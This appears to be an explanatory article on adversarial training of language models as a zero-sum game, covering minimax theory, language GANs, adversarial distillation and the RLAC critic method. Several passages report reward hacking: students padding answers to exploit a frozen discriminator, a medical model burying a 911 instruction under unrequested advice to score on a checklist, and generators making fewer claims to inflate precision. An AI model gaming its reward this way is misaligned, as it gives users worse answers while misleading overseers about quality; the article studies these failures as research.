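# Adversarial training of language models as a zero-sum game

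## What does it mean to train a language model as a zero-sum game?

Adversarial training improves a language model by making it compete with a second model that earns reward whenever the first one fails. The first model, the generator, writes answers. The second, the adversary, may try to distinguish those answers from reference text, find mistakes in them, or write the prompts most likely to cause mistakes. After each round, a judge decides which model won, and the models learn from the result. The advantage over a fixed set of test questions is that the adversary can adapt as the generator's weaknesses change.

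A zero-sum game is a contest in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Mathematicians have known a good deal about such games since the 1920s, but applying their results to a language model first requires treating the model as a player with a strategy.

### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives π(*y*|*x*), the probability that the model writes answer *y* to prompt *x*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated this distribution over answers as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for language models, the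 prompt is the situation and the entire answer is the action. One prompt and one answer usually make up a complete episode, with nothing carried over to the next.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy to raise its average reward *r*(*x*, *y*), a number assigned to each pair of prompt *x* and answer *y*. The training program samples the model's answers to a set of prompts, scores them, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to write an ideal answer, as long as better answers can be recognised.

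For computer code, the reward can come from running the program. For matters of taste, it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four continuations of a passage. On tasks about style, a model trained with 5,000 such choices produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

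A reward model is only trustworthy on text similar to what it learned from, and a policy under strong pressure to score well can drift a long way from there. In one of their experiments the reward was a score for positive sentiment, and Ziegler and colleagues note that maximising it without restraint would have produced incoherent text. The usual restraint is a KL penalty. The training program keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model ρ, and replaces the reward with

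$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the current policy gives some answer ten times the probability that the reference model does. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β set to 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. An answer whose probability has not changed loses nothing. The average log ratio over answers that the current policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Increasing β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to change in ways that increase reward. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use this penalty in 2026.

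The setup so far has one learner and a fixed target. In adversarial training, the generator's reward also depends on what another model does, so it is no longer obvious what "the best policy" means.

### A game with no safe fixed choice

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so the first player's payoff determines the second's. The first player tries to maximize that number, and the second tries to minimize it.

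Suppose a generator writes short biographies and can get either the dates or the places right, but not both. The adversary can check one date or one place, and must choose which before it receives the text. The numbers below are the generator's points. They come from an exercise in *Zero-sum games* (2025), a set of course notes, and the biographies serve only to illustrate them.

| | Adversary checks a date | Adversary checks a place |
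|---|---|---|
| Generator is careful with dates | 3 | 0 |
| Generator is careful with places | 1 | 2 |

If the generator is always careful with dates, the adversary should check places, and the generator scores 0. The generator should then switch to being careful with places, which raises its score to 2. The adversary should respond by checking dates, which cuts the score to 1, so the generator should return to dates and score 3. The adversary then goes back to checking places, and the cycle repeats. Each move is a best response, meaning the choice that scores highest against a fixed opponent. For every pair of fixed choices, one of the players can do better by switching.

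The way out is to randomise. Let the generator be careful with dates with probability *p*. Its average score is

- 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* if the adversary checks a date,
- 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p* if the adversary checks a place.

The adversary will pick whichever is lower, so the generator does best where the two are equal. That happens at *p* = 1/4, where the average score is 1.5 whatever the adversary does. The adversary can calculate its best strategy the same way. If it checks dates with probability *q*, the generator averages 3*q* by being careful with dates and 2 − *q* by being careful with places. These are equal at *q* = 1/2, where the generator averages 1.5 whichever it chooses.

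These mixed strategies (strategies that choose at random with set probabilities) form a Nash equilibrium: each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The value of the game, also called its minimax value, is 1.5. This is both the highest average payoff the generator can guarantee itself against any opponent and the lowest to which the adversary can limit it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two quantities are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided the players may randomise. The generator chooses dates only a quarter of the time, although the largest payoff in the table is there, because the adversary would stop checking dates if the generator chose them more often.

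At equilibrium, a player loses nothing if the opponent knows its probabilities, but it can lose a lot if the opponent sees its actual move before choosing. If the adversary reads the biography before deciding what to check, the generator can secure only 1 point, by always being careful with places. It can secure 2 points if the check is revealed before it writes. The order of moves matters for language models because in most of their games one player moves second.

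Language models otherwise fit game theory rather well. A policy is a probability distribution over texts, which is what a mixed strategy is, and there are finitely many texts of limited length. But training adjusts the weights of a network rather than setting the probability of each text separately. To apply to the weights, the minimax theorem needs a payoff that is convex in one player's weights and concave in the other's. Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics* that games between neural networks typically lack this property, in which case there may be several candidate solutions with different values, or none at all.

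### The general objective

Put a language model in the generator's place, and any model that profits from its failures in the adversary's, and the game becomes

$$\max_{\pi_G}\ \min_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J\big]$$

Here π_G and π_A are the policies of the generator and the adversary, *J* is the score that the judge gives the generator for one round, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and over the texts that the two models write. For any generator, the strongest adversary is the one that lowers its average score the most. The best generator is the one with the highest average score against its own strongest adversary.

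*RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, arrives at this formula from a practical problem. A biography is correct only if all its claims are correct, and a program only if it handles every input. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and checking every input is impossible. But an answer meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is worst at, so if a sufficiently good adversary identifies that requirement, the judge only has to check that one. If the adversary misses the error, a bad answer passes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of objective for safety. Its adversary writes the prompt, and a reward model rates the prompt and the response together on a scale from −1 to 1.

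Every game of this kind has four parts, two of which are the players: a generator and an adversary. The generator is the model that people will eventually use. The adversary can be a separate network or the same network working under different instructions. In the system of Liu and colleagues, for example, one model writes the attack and then answers it. Strictly, self-play means that one model plays both sides, but the term also covers any training in which the opponents learn at the same time.

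The third part is the judge, which may be a classifier, a reward model, a person or a program. A judge is called a validator if it checks claims against something outside the game, such as an encyclopedia or the result of running the code. The judge determines what counts as failure, so the generator receives no penalty for a mistake the judge misses.

The fourth is the update rule, which turns the scores into changes in the weights. *RLAC* samples several answers to each prompt and sorts them by whether they pass the validator. It then applies direct preference optimisation, which makes the passing answers more probable relative to the failing ones, using a frozen reference model as the baseline. Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a per-token KL penalty. The rule must also specify which models are updated and when. In *RLAC*, updating the adversary is optional, and without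 that step the generator trains against a fixed opponent.

In one example round of *RLAC*, the generator writes a biography of Michael Jackson. The adversary picks out one claim that is probably false, and the validator checks it. If the claim is false, the adversary gets 1 and the generator 0; if it is true, the rewards are reversed. These rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing which result is better for each model.

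### Where the idea comes from

Contests between two learning networks became prominent in 2014, with pictures rather than text. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) pairs a generator, which produces pictures, with a discriminator, which looks at a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The discriminator is rewarded for being correct, and the generator is rewarded for pictures that make the discriminator wrong. Training alternates between a few steps for the discriminator (one in the original experiments) and one step for the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks could represent any function, the game would have a unique solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator outputs a probability of one half for every picture. Real networks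 can't represent every function, and their training can circle a solution without settling on it. Each network's objective also changes as the other learns, which *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, contrasts with the fixed objectives used to train today's large language models and most image generators. Both *RLAC* and the system of Liu and colleagues accordingly start from a language model that has already learned to write in the ordinary way, and add the game afterwards.

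The other ancestor is a defence for image classifiers. Changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the remedy as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the permitted change δ to the picture *x* that gives the largest error *L* on the true label *y*. The outer part is the training, which looks for weights θ that keep even that error small. (The signs are the reverse of those in the language-model formula because *L* measures error, not success.) The adversary here is a search procedure that carries nothing over from one picture to the next. If the worst-case error really is small, no permitted change can fool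 the classifier, even one found by an attack that nobody has thought of yet. In practice the search can miss the worst case, so Mądry and colleagues could report only accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, which was over 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The guarantee also covers only the set 𝒮 of permitted changes. For pictures this set is easy to define, for example by limiting how much any pixel may change, but nobody has a comparable definition of everything a person might type into a chatbot.

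### Three kinds of adversary

Language-model training uses adaptations of both. A *discriminator* learns to tell the generator's text from reference text. A *critic* reads a finished answer and identifies a specific point where the answer probably fails. An *attacker* writes prompts meant to make the generator fail; in this setup, the generator is called the *defender*.

Suppose the task is to write a short biography of Marie Curie, and the generator writes that she won her second Nobel Prize in 1910. A discriminator receives this biography and others from a source such as an encyclopedia, and outputs the probability that each one is genuine. It may well detect the generator's biography by its style, without checking the date. A critic receives the request and the biography and outputs a claim to check, "the second prize was in 1910", which a validator can look up and find to be wrong by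 a year. An attacker acts before any biography is written. It produces a new request, perhaps for an account of how Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes, celebrated her third, and wins if the defender describes the celebration.

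## How does a model learn from a discriminator that compares its text with a reference?

When the adversary is a discriminator, nobody has to define good writing, because the reference texts serve as the standard. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the game down for pictures, but the formula works for anything that has a probability distribution:

$$\min_G\ \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

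Here *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that text *x* came from the reference collection, *p*_ref is the distribution of reference texts, and *p*_G is the distribution of the generator's texts. A perfect discriminator would give every reference text a probability of one and every generated text a probability of zero, so both terms would reach their maximum of zero.

### The best discriminator and the equilibrium

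Hold the generator fixed. Each text *x* then contributes *p*_ref(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p*_G(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*)) to the total. The derivative with respect to *D*(*x*) is *p*_ref(*x*)/*D*(*x*) − *p*_G(*x*)/(1 − *D*(*x*)), which is zero at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_G(x)}$$

A sentence that makes up 3% of the reference collection and 1% of the generator's output should therefore get a score of 0.75. No discriminator, however large, can improve on this, because the sentence comes from both sources.

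Putting *D\** back into the objective gives the generator's score against its strongest opponent:

$$-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_G)$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their equal mixture. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the generator minimizes the total by reproducing the reference distribution exactly. As in the game with pictures, the best discriminator then outputs one half for every text, which makes the value of the game −log 4 (about −1.39).

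Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that alternating updates lead to this point under generous assumptions: both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its best response before each generator update, and the updates change the probabilities directly rather than the weights of a network. Early in training, the generator's poor output is so easy to recognise that *D* is close to zero, and small changes to the generator barely affect log(1 − *D*). The generator is therefore usually trained to maximise log *D* instead, which has the same fixed point but gives a much stronger signal at this stage.

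### Why sampled words block the gradient

An image generator turns random noise into pixels through a smooth function. The discriminator's gradient shows how to adjust each pixel to make the picture look more genuine, and backpropagation carries that gradient back to the generator's weights. A language model, however, computes probabilities and then draws a token. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explained that the image method fails for text because a slight change to a word makes little sense when the vocabulary probably has no word that differs slightly in the right direction.

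Policy gradients avoid the problem. The generator's average reward is the sum over all texts of *p*_θ(*x*)*R*(*x*), where θ stands for its weights and *R*(*x*) is the discriminator's score. With the discriminator held still, only the probabilities depend on θ. Since the gradient of *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

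The right-hand side is an average over texts that the generator writes, so a program can estimate it by sampling some texts, scoring them, and making each one more probable in proportion to its score. The discriminator only has to supply a number for each text. The estimate is noisy because it depends on which texts were sampled. Subtracting a typical score from each score reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

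A second difficulty is that the discriminator scores only complete texts. To estimate the value of a word in the middle of a sentence, SeqGAN finishes the sentence several times from that word onwards and averages the discriminator's scores.

### The first language GANs

Yu and colleagues wanted to address exposure bias, a defect of ordinary maximum-likelihood training. This training has a model predict each next word of a passage that a person wrote. When the model writes on its own, it has to continue from its own words, and an early mistake can lead to a context that training never covered. A GAN (generative adversarial network) seemed a natural solution because its generator generates its own text during training.

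SeqGAN first trained its generator by maximum likelihood, then trained the discriminator on the generator's samples, and then alternated between training the two. It beat likelihood training on synthetic data and in generating poems, speeches and music. A series of variants followed, and most reported better text than SeqGAN's.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) found that the usual tests measured the quality of each sentence and ignored the variety across sentences. In the synthetic test, a known network produces the training data, and a model's score depends on how improbable that network finds the model's sentences (lower is better). Likelihood training had scored 9.40, SeqGAN 8.74 and its successor LeakGAN 7.04. Caccia and colleagues lowered the likelihood model's temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely words. At a temperature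 of 0.4 it scored 5.50. Close to zero it scored 4.58, the best result, although a model at that setting writes the same sentence over and over.

They then varied the temperature of every model and compared quality at equal levels of diversity. The likelihood model matched or beat every GAN they tried across the whole range, even though they had given their own GAN six times as many tuning runs. They also saw the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the early progress with GANs may therefore have come from making the output less varied, which lowering the temperature also does.

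Language GANs improved somewhat after that. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) used no likelihood training. Its discriminator was regularised and scored each word as it was generated, and very large batches reduced noise. The resulting model was comparable to a likelihood-trained model on several measures of quality and diversity, but its perplexity on news text was 154, against 42 for the likelihood-trained model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. *InitialGAN* (2022) reported the first language GAN to beat likelihood training without any pre-training, but it generated text word by word during training, which made it too slow for large datasets.

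### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Adversarial training became more useful once the generator and the discriminator could both start out as capable language models. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher's token probabilities are available, the student can match them directly. But companies that sell access to a model often return only its text. The standard method is then to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which brings back exposure bias.

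*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), in which the student is the generator and the teacher's answers are the reference. The main teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output layer that gives each answer a single score. It compares two answers to the same prompt, which the original discriminator did not do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into chances of winning, the probability that the teacher's answer *y*_t beats the student's answer *y*_s is σ(*D*(*y*_t) − *D*(*y*_s)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The game is

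$$\max_G\ \min_D\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(y_s)\big)\big]$$

If the teacher's and student's answers get equal scores, the discriminator gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.5, and the discriminator's loss is 0.69. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The discriminator is trained to widen this gap, and the student is trained to close it by writing answers that score higher.

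Chi and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to them. Training starts with a warm-up: for one pass through the data, the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to rank those answers above the student's. Two adversarial passes follow. In each round:

1. The student writes eight answers to every prompt in a batch of 256.
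2. The discriminator scores them. The program subtracts the average score of the eight, divides by their standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more probable, subject to a small KL penalty.
3. The discriminator updates on eight pairs per prompt, each of which sets one student answer against the same teacher answer.

Training runs for about 2,400 steps, which took around 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs for the largest student. It makes no calls to the teacher. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with methods that keep sending the student's new answers to the teacher for grading, at considerable cost.

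To evaluate the students, Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 500 held-out prompts and grade each student's answers against its own. A score of 50 means a model's answers were rated equal to GPT-4o's. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
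| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The largest student ended up slightly ahead of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, but it was already within 1.7 points before any distillation, so the test hardly separates the two models. GAD also lengthened the student's answers from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. GPT-4o graded the answers under instructions to consider their level of detail, which may have favoured longer ones.

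The comparison with fine-tuning is better evidence. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher, GAD scored higher than fine-tuning for all five students on all four test sets. On Dolly, a set of instructions from outside the training data, fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Human raters preferred GAD's answers to those of the original and fine-tuned students more than half the time in almost all comparisons, and preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, so copying phrases apparently helped less than practising whole answers.

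The student and discriminator need to be evenly matched. For the 7-billion-parameter student, skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator telling the student's text from the reference too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the older loss, which classifies each answer separately, lowered the same student's score by a full point.

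### What happens if the discriminator stops learning

A discriminator that no longer updates is a fixed reward model, so Chi and colleagues froze one to test whether it helps to keep updating the discriminator during training. They fine-tuned a student for one pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

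The likely reason is that a frozen discriminator was never trained to classify the strange answers that its own rewards encourage. If a discriminator that is still being trained starts to reward length, the student writes longer answers. Those answers enter the next batch labelled as the student's, so length stops being a sign of the teacher. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) found the same weakness in a much simpler discriminator that used only an answer's length and topics. When that discriminator was frozen, its scores had a correlation of more than 0.9 with length. Refitting it during training suppressed the exploitation, though the paper claims this only for the failure it observed, not for others.

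### Keeping old negatives

Continual updating has a cost of its own, because the student's reward changes every time the student does. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out how. Write τ for the teacher's distribution over answers to a prompt and *q* for the distribution of the student answers that the discriminator trains on, its negatives. For two possible answers *i* and *j*, the discriminator meets "*i* from the teacher, *j* from the student" in proportion to τ(*i*)*q*(*j*), and the reverse in proportion to τ(*j*)*q*(*i*). The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of these proportions. This holds for every pair if the score of answer *y* is

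$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The best discriminator scores an answer by how much more often the teacher gives it than the student does. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student does the opposite. A then scores log 16, or 2.77, more than B. If a later update changes how often the student gives each answer, this gap changes too. When the student stops making an error, the error also disappears from the discriminator's training data, though the student may well make it again.

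Ma and colleagues keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with a prompt, a teacher answer and a student answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool and half from the current student, so a single round of student output has less influence on the reward. The student still learns only from fresh answers. In the example, if the pool holds A and B equally often, the discriminator's negatives are 35% A and 65% B. The gap shrinks to 2.01, but A remains the better answer.

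They trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on GPT-5-Chat's answers, with the same amount of discriminator training as GAD. Three judge models graded the results on four test sets. The pool beat GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, by averages of 1.0 to 2.0 points. Because those combinations share prompts and answers, they amount to far fewer than 24 independent confirmations. GAD also did worse in their rerun than in its original results. Under one judge, its average lead over plain fine-tuning for the Qwen student was only 0.1 points.

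Keeping old answers also helped in a different system. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a discriminator to pick out the expert's answer from a pair, and they store all past answers for it to train on. Without the stored answers, their smallest model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

Ma and colleagues also recorded how often the discriminator could tell new student answers from the teacher's. At equilibrium it would be right half the time. In their first main run, it was right 89% of the time on average with GAD and 90% with the pool. The discriminator was steadier with the pool, falling below 50% accuracy once in 748 updates instead of six times. The students' grades therefore improved even though the game was far from equilibrium.

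### Resembling a reference is not being correct

Even a perfectly trained model would only imitate the reference, including its errors. If 5% of the biographies in a reference encyclopedia contain a wrong date, 5% of the model's biographies would too. Until the model reaches that point, its reward depends on whichever differences the discriminator can detect, and differences in style are usually easier to detect than factual errors.

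Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, compared rewards from a discriminator with rewards from program tests by training a model to repair faulty programs. When the discriminator was the only source of reward, the model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but it did not repair more programs. Damani and colleagues suggest that this is because the size of an edit is visible in every example, while correctness is only implicit. When the tests were the only source of reward, the model repaired more programs, but usually by rewriting them from scratch despite instructions not to. Multiplying the two rewards raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits close to human size. In a separate experiment on stories, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, which made the length of the generator's stories swing up and down. Giving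 the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training more stable.

In *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in models that answer questions about pictures. They added a discriminator stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The stage brought the form of the model's answers closer to the reference but barely changed the smaller model's average accuracy, which went from 56.8% to 57.2%. After reinforcement learning, however, that model reached 66.2%, against 61.8% without the discriminator stage. When the discriminator received the answers but not the pictures, the final figure was only 62.3%. Such a discriminator can reward a description for sounding like the reference but can't check the description against the picture.

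One remedy is to change which solutions the discriminator learns to tell apart. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels the model's solutions as positive or negative by whether they reach the expert's answer, and adds expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negatives, so that writing in the expert's style is not enough to earn a high score.

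Cai and colleagues use a more capable discriminator that reasons in writing before it chooses between the expert's answer and the model's, or declares a tie. They tested it on a puzzle that asks for four numbers to be combined to make 24, where solutions can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model trained with this discriminator solved 54.4% of the puzzles, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning on expert answers and 57.7% after training with a program that checked every solution. A discriminator can apparently learn to look for correctness when it is easy to check. The gap between the discriminator and the checking program was wider on general mathematics problems, which are harder to check, often as hard as they are to solve. Their largest model reached 57.5% on these with the discriminator and 66.2% with a checker.

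## How does a model learn from a critic that looks for its errors?

A critic has to identify a specific error that a validator can check, whereas a discriminator can reward an answer just for sounding like the reference. *RLAC* is the clearest example of training with a critic.

### From every requirement to the worst one

Let *R*(*x*, *y*, *c*) be 1 if answer *y* to prompt *x* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is right only if it meets every requirement in the set *C*(*x*), such as the truth of each claim in a biography, so the generator should maximise

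$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_G(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\prod_{c\in C(x)}R(x,y,c)\Big]$$

A product of ones and zeros is 1 if every factor is 1, and a single 0 makes it 0. The same is true of the smallest factor, so

$$\prod_{c\in C(x)}R(x,y,c)=\min_{c\in C(x)}R(x,y,c)$$

This saves no work yet, since finding the smallest factor could still mean checking them all. *RLAC* gives the search to the critic, which names one requirement according to its policy π_A. The average of *R* over the critic's choices can't be lower than the smallest *R*. A critic that names a failed requirement whenever there is one brings the average down to exactly that value. Because the critic chooses after reading the answer, one critic can do this for every answer, and the objective becomes

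$$\max_{\pi_G}\ \min_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_G(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_A(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

Training against a critic matches the original objective only if the critic is perfect. An imperfect critic sometimes names a requirement that a faulty answer meets, which can only raise the generator's score. The generator's average reward in training is therefore an upper bound on the share of its answers that are completely right.

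### How much a weak critic overstates

Suppose a biography makes ten claims, two of them false. Its true score is 0 because it is not completely right. A critic that picks a claim at random will pick a true one eight times out of ten, so the generator's expected reward is 0.8 and the biography looks fairly reliable. With a critic that finds a false claim 90% of the time, the expected reward for the same biography is 0.1.

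Random checking needs many more checks to do as well as the good critic. Four different claims chosen at random would all be true a third of the time. The good critic has a 10% chance of missing both errors with one check, and random checking needs seven to get below that.

The model also learns different things from the two critics. With the random critic, the expected reward is the share of claims that are true, so correcting one of the two errors raises it from 0.8 to 0.9. With the good critic, correcting one error does not raise the expected reward if the critic is equally good at finding the other, but correcting both raises it from 0.1 to 1.

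Averaging scores works badly when some requirements matter much more than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model to give medical advice by adding up points from a checklist. The model learned to compensate for missing the one decision that mattered by adding unrequested advice. In one emergency, the instruction to call 911 appeared only after 2,165 characters. The model covered more of the checklist, but its answers were rated less appropriate than the untrained model's on physicians' criteria not used in training. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss.

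### One iteration of RLAC

In the biography experiments, an iteration runs as follows:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of each person.
2. The critic reads each biography and returns a short reason, the number of a sentence, and the suspect claim in at most eight words.
3. The validator checks that the claim really appears in that sentence, and then looks it up in Wikipedia. Without the first check, the critic could win by inventing a false claim that the biography never made.
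4. The training program pairs biographies that passed with biographies of the same person that failed, and updates the generator.
5. The critic makes four proposals for each biography. The program pairs those that exposed a real error with those that the validator rejected, and updates the critic in the same way.

Both updates use direct preference optimisation. For a passing answer *y*⁺ and a failing answer *y*⁻, the generator's loss is

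$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_G(y^+\mid x)}{\rho(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_G(y^-\mid x)}{\rho(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where ρ is the frozen reference model. Before any training the two ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the passing answer and halving that of the failing one lowers the loss to 0.63.

As long as the validator is accurate, the critic's mistakes harm the generator's training only when it misses an error and a bad biography passes. The critic can't make a good biography fail by reporting an error that isn't there.

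The method also depends on the critic being imperfect, because it learns from pairs of passing and failing biographies. The untrained generator's longer biographies contained about twelve false claims each, so a perfect critic would have failed nearly all of them, leaving almost no passing biographies to pair with the failing ones. *EvoRubrics* (2026) addresses this problem by training a model to write grading criteria and rewarding it partly for criteria on which the candidate answers get different scores.

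### Fewer errors with fewer checks

The generator and critic both started as copies of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training biographies were about 120 people, and the test biographies were about 50 others. The main measure, FactScore, is the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. The results below are for the larger model and eight-sentence biographies.

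| Training | True claims | False claims | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and made 5.7 times fewer validator calls. For four-sentence biographies it made 4.4 times fewer, a smaller reduction that would be expected if the number of calls needed to check every claim grows with length. The evidence for fewer calls is more convincing than the evidence for better accuracy, because RLAC's biographies had 0.8 fewer false claims than FactTune-FS's but also 0.8 fewer true ones, and the same checking tool supplied both the training reward and the test score.

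Three false claims per biography is still far from the stated aim of none. By the sixteenth round of training, about 60% of the claims that the critic challenged were true. The generator was therefore winning most rounds even though nearly all of its biographies probably contained errors. This is the same overstatement as in the worked example, on a larger scale.

For programs, the critic writes an input meant to cause a failure, and the validator runs both the generator's program and a reference solution on it. RLAC trained on 2,000 problems, while its main rival, AceCoder-Rule, used 22,000 and ran the dataset's own tests on every program. Averaged over nine benchmark scores, RLAC raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 50.8 to 53.2 and its instruction-tuned version from 55.1 to 56.6, while AceCoder-Rule reached 52.3 and 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests and AceCoder-Rule ran 7.86 million,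 about 40 times as many, though much of that difference comes from RLAC's smaller problem set.

### Fixed critics and random validators

*RLAC* tested whether the critic needs to keep learning by comparing the trained critic with a frozen one on the smaller model. The generator trained against the frozen critic had the higher FactScore, 0.825 against 0.817, but it achieved this by saying less. It made 17.8 true claims per biography, compared with 21.6 for the generator trained against the learning critic and 19.6 for the untrained model.

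*RLAC* treats making fewer claims as inflated precision, but the objective of satisfying every requirement encourages it. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, ten claims are all true 35% of the time and five claims 59% of the time. A generator trained on this objective should therefore make fewer claims, unless one of the requirements is to be informative.

The critics' results during training are better evidence in favor of updating them. The share of true claims among those the frozen critic challenged rose quickly to about 81%. Since roughly 82% of all claims in the finished biographies were true, the frozen critic was probably doing little better than picking claims at random. In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. Updating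 the critic had only a small effect on the final programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, the generator scored 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

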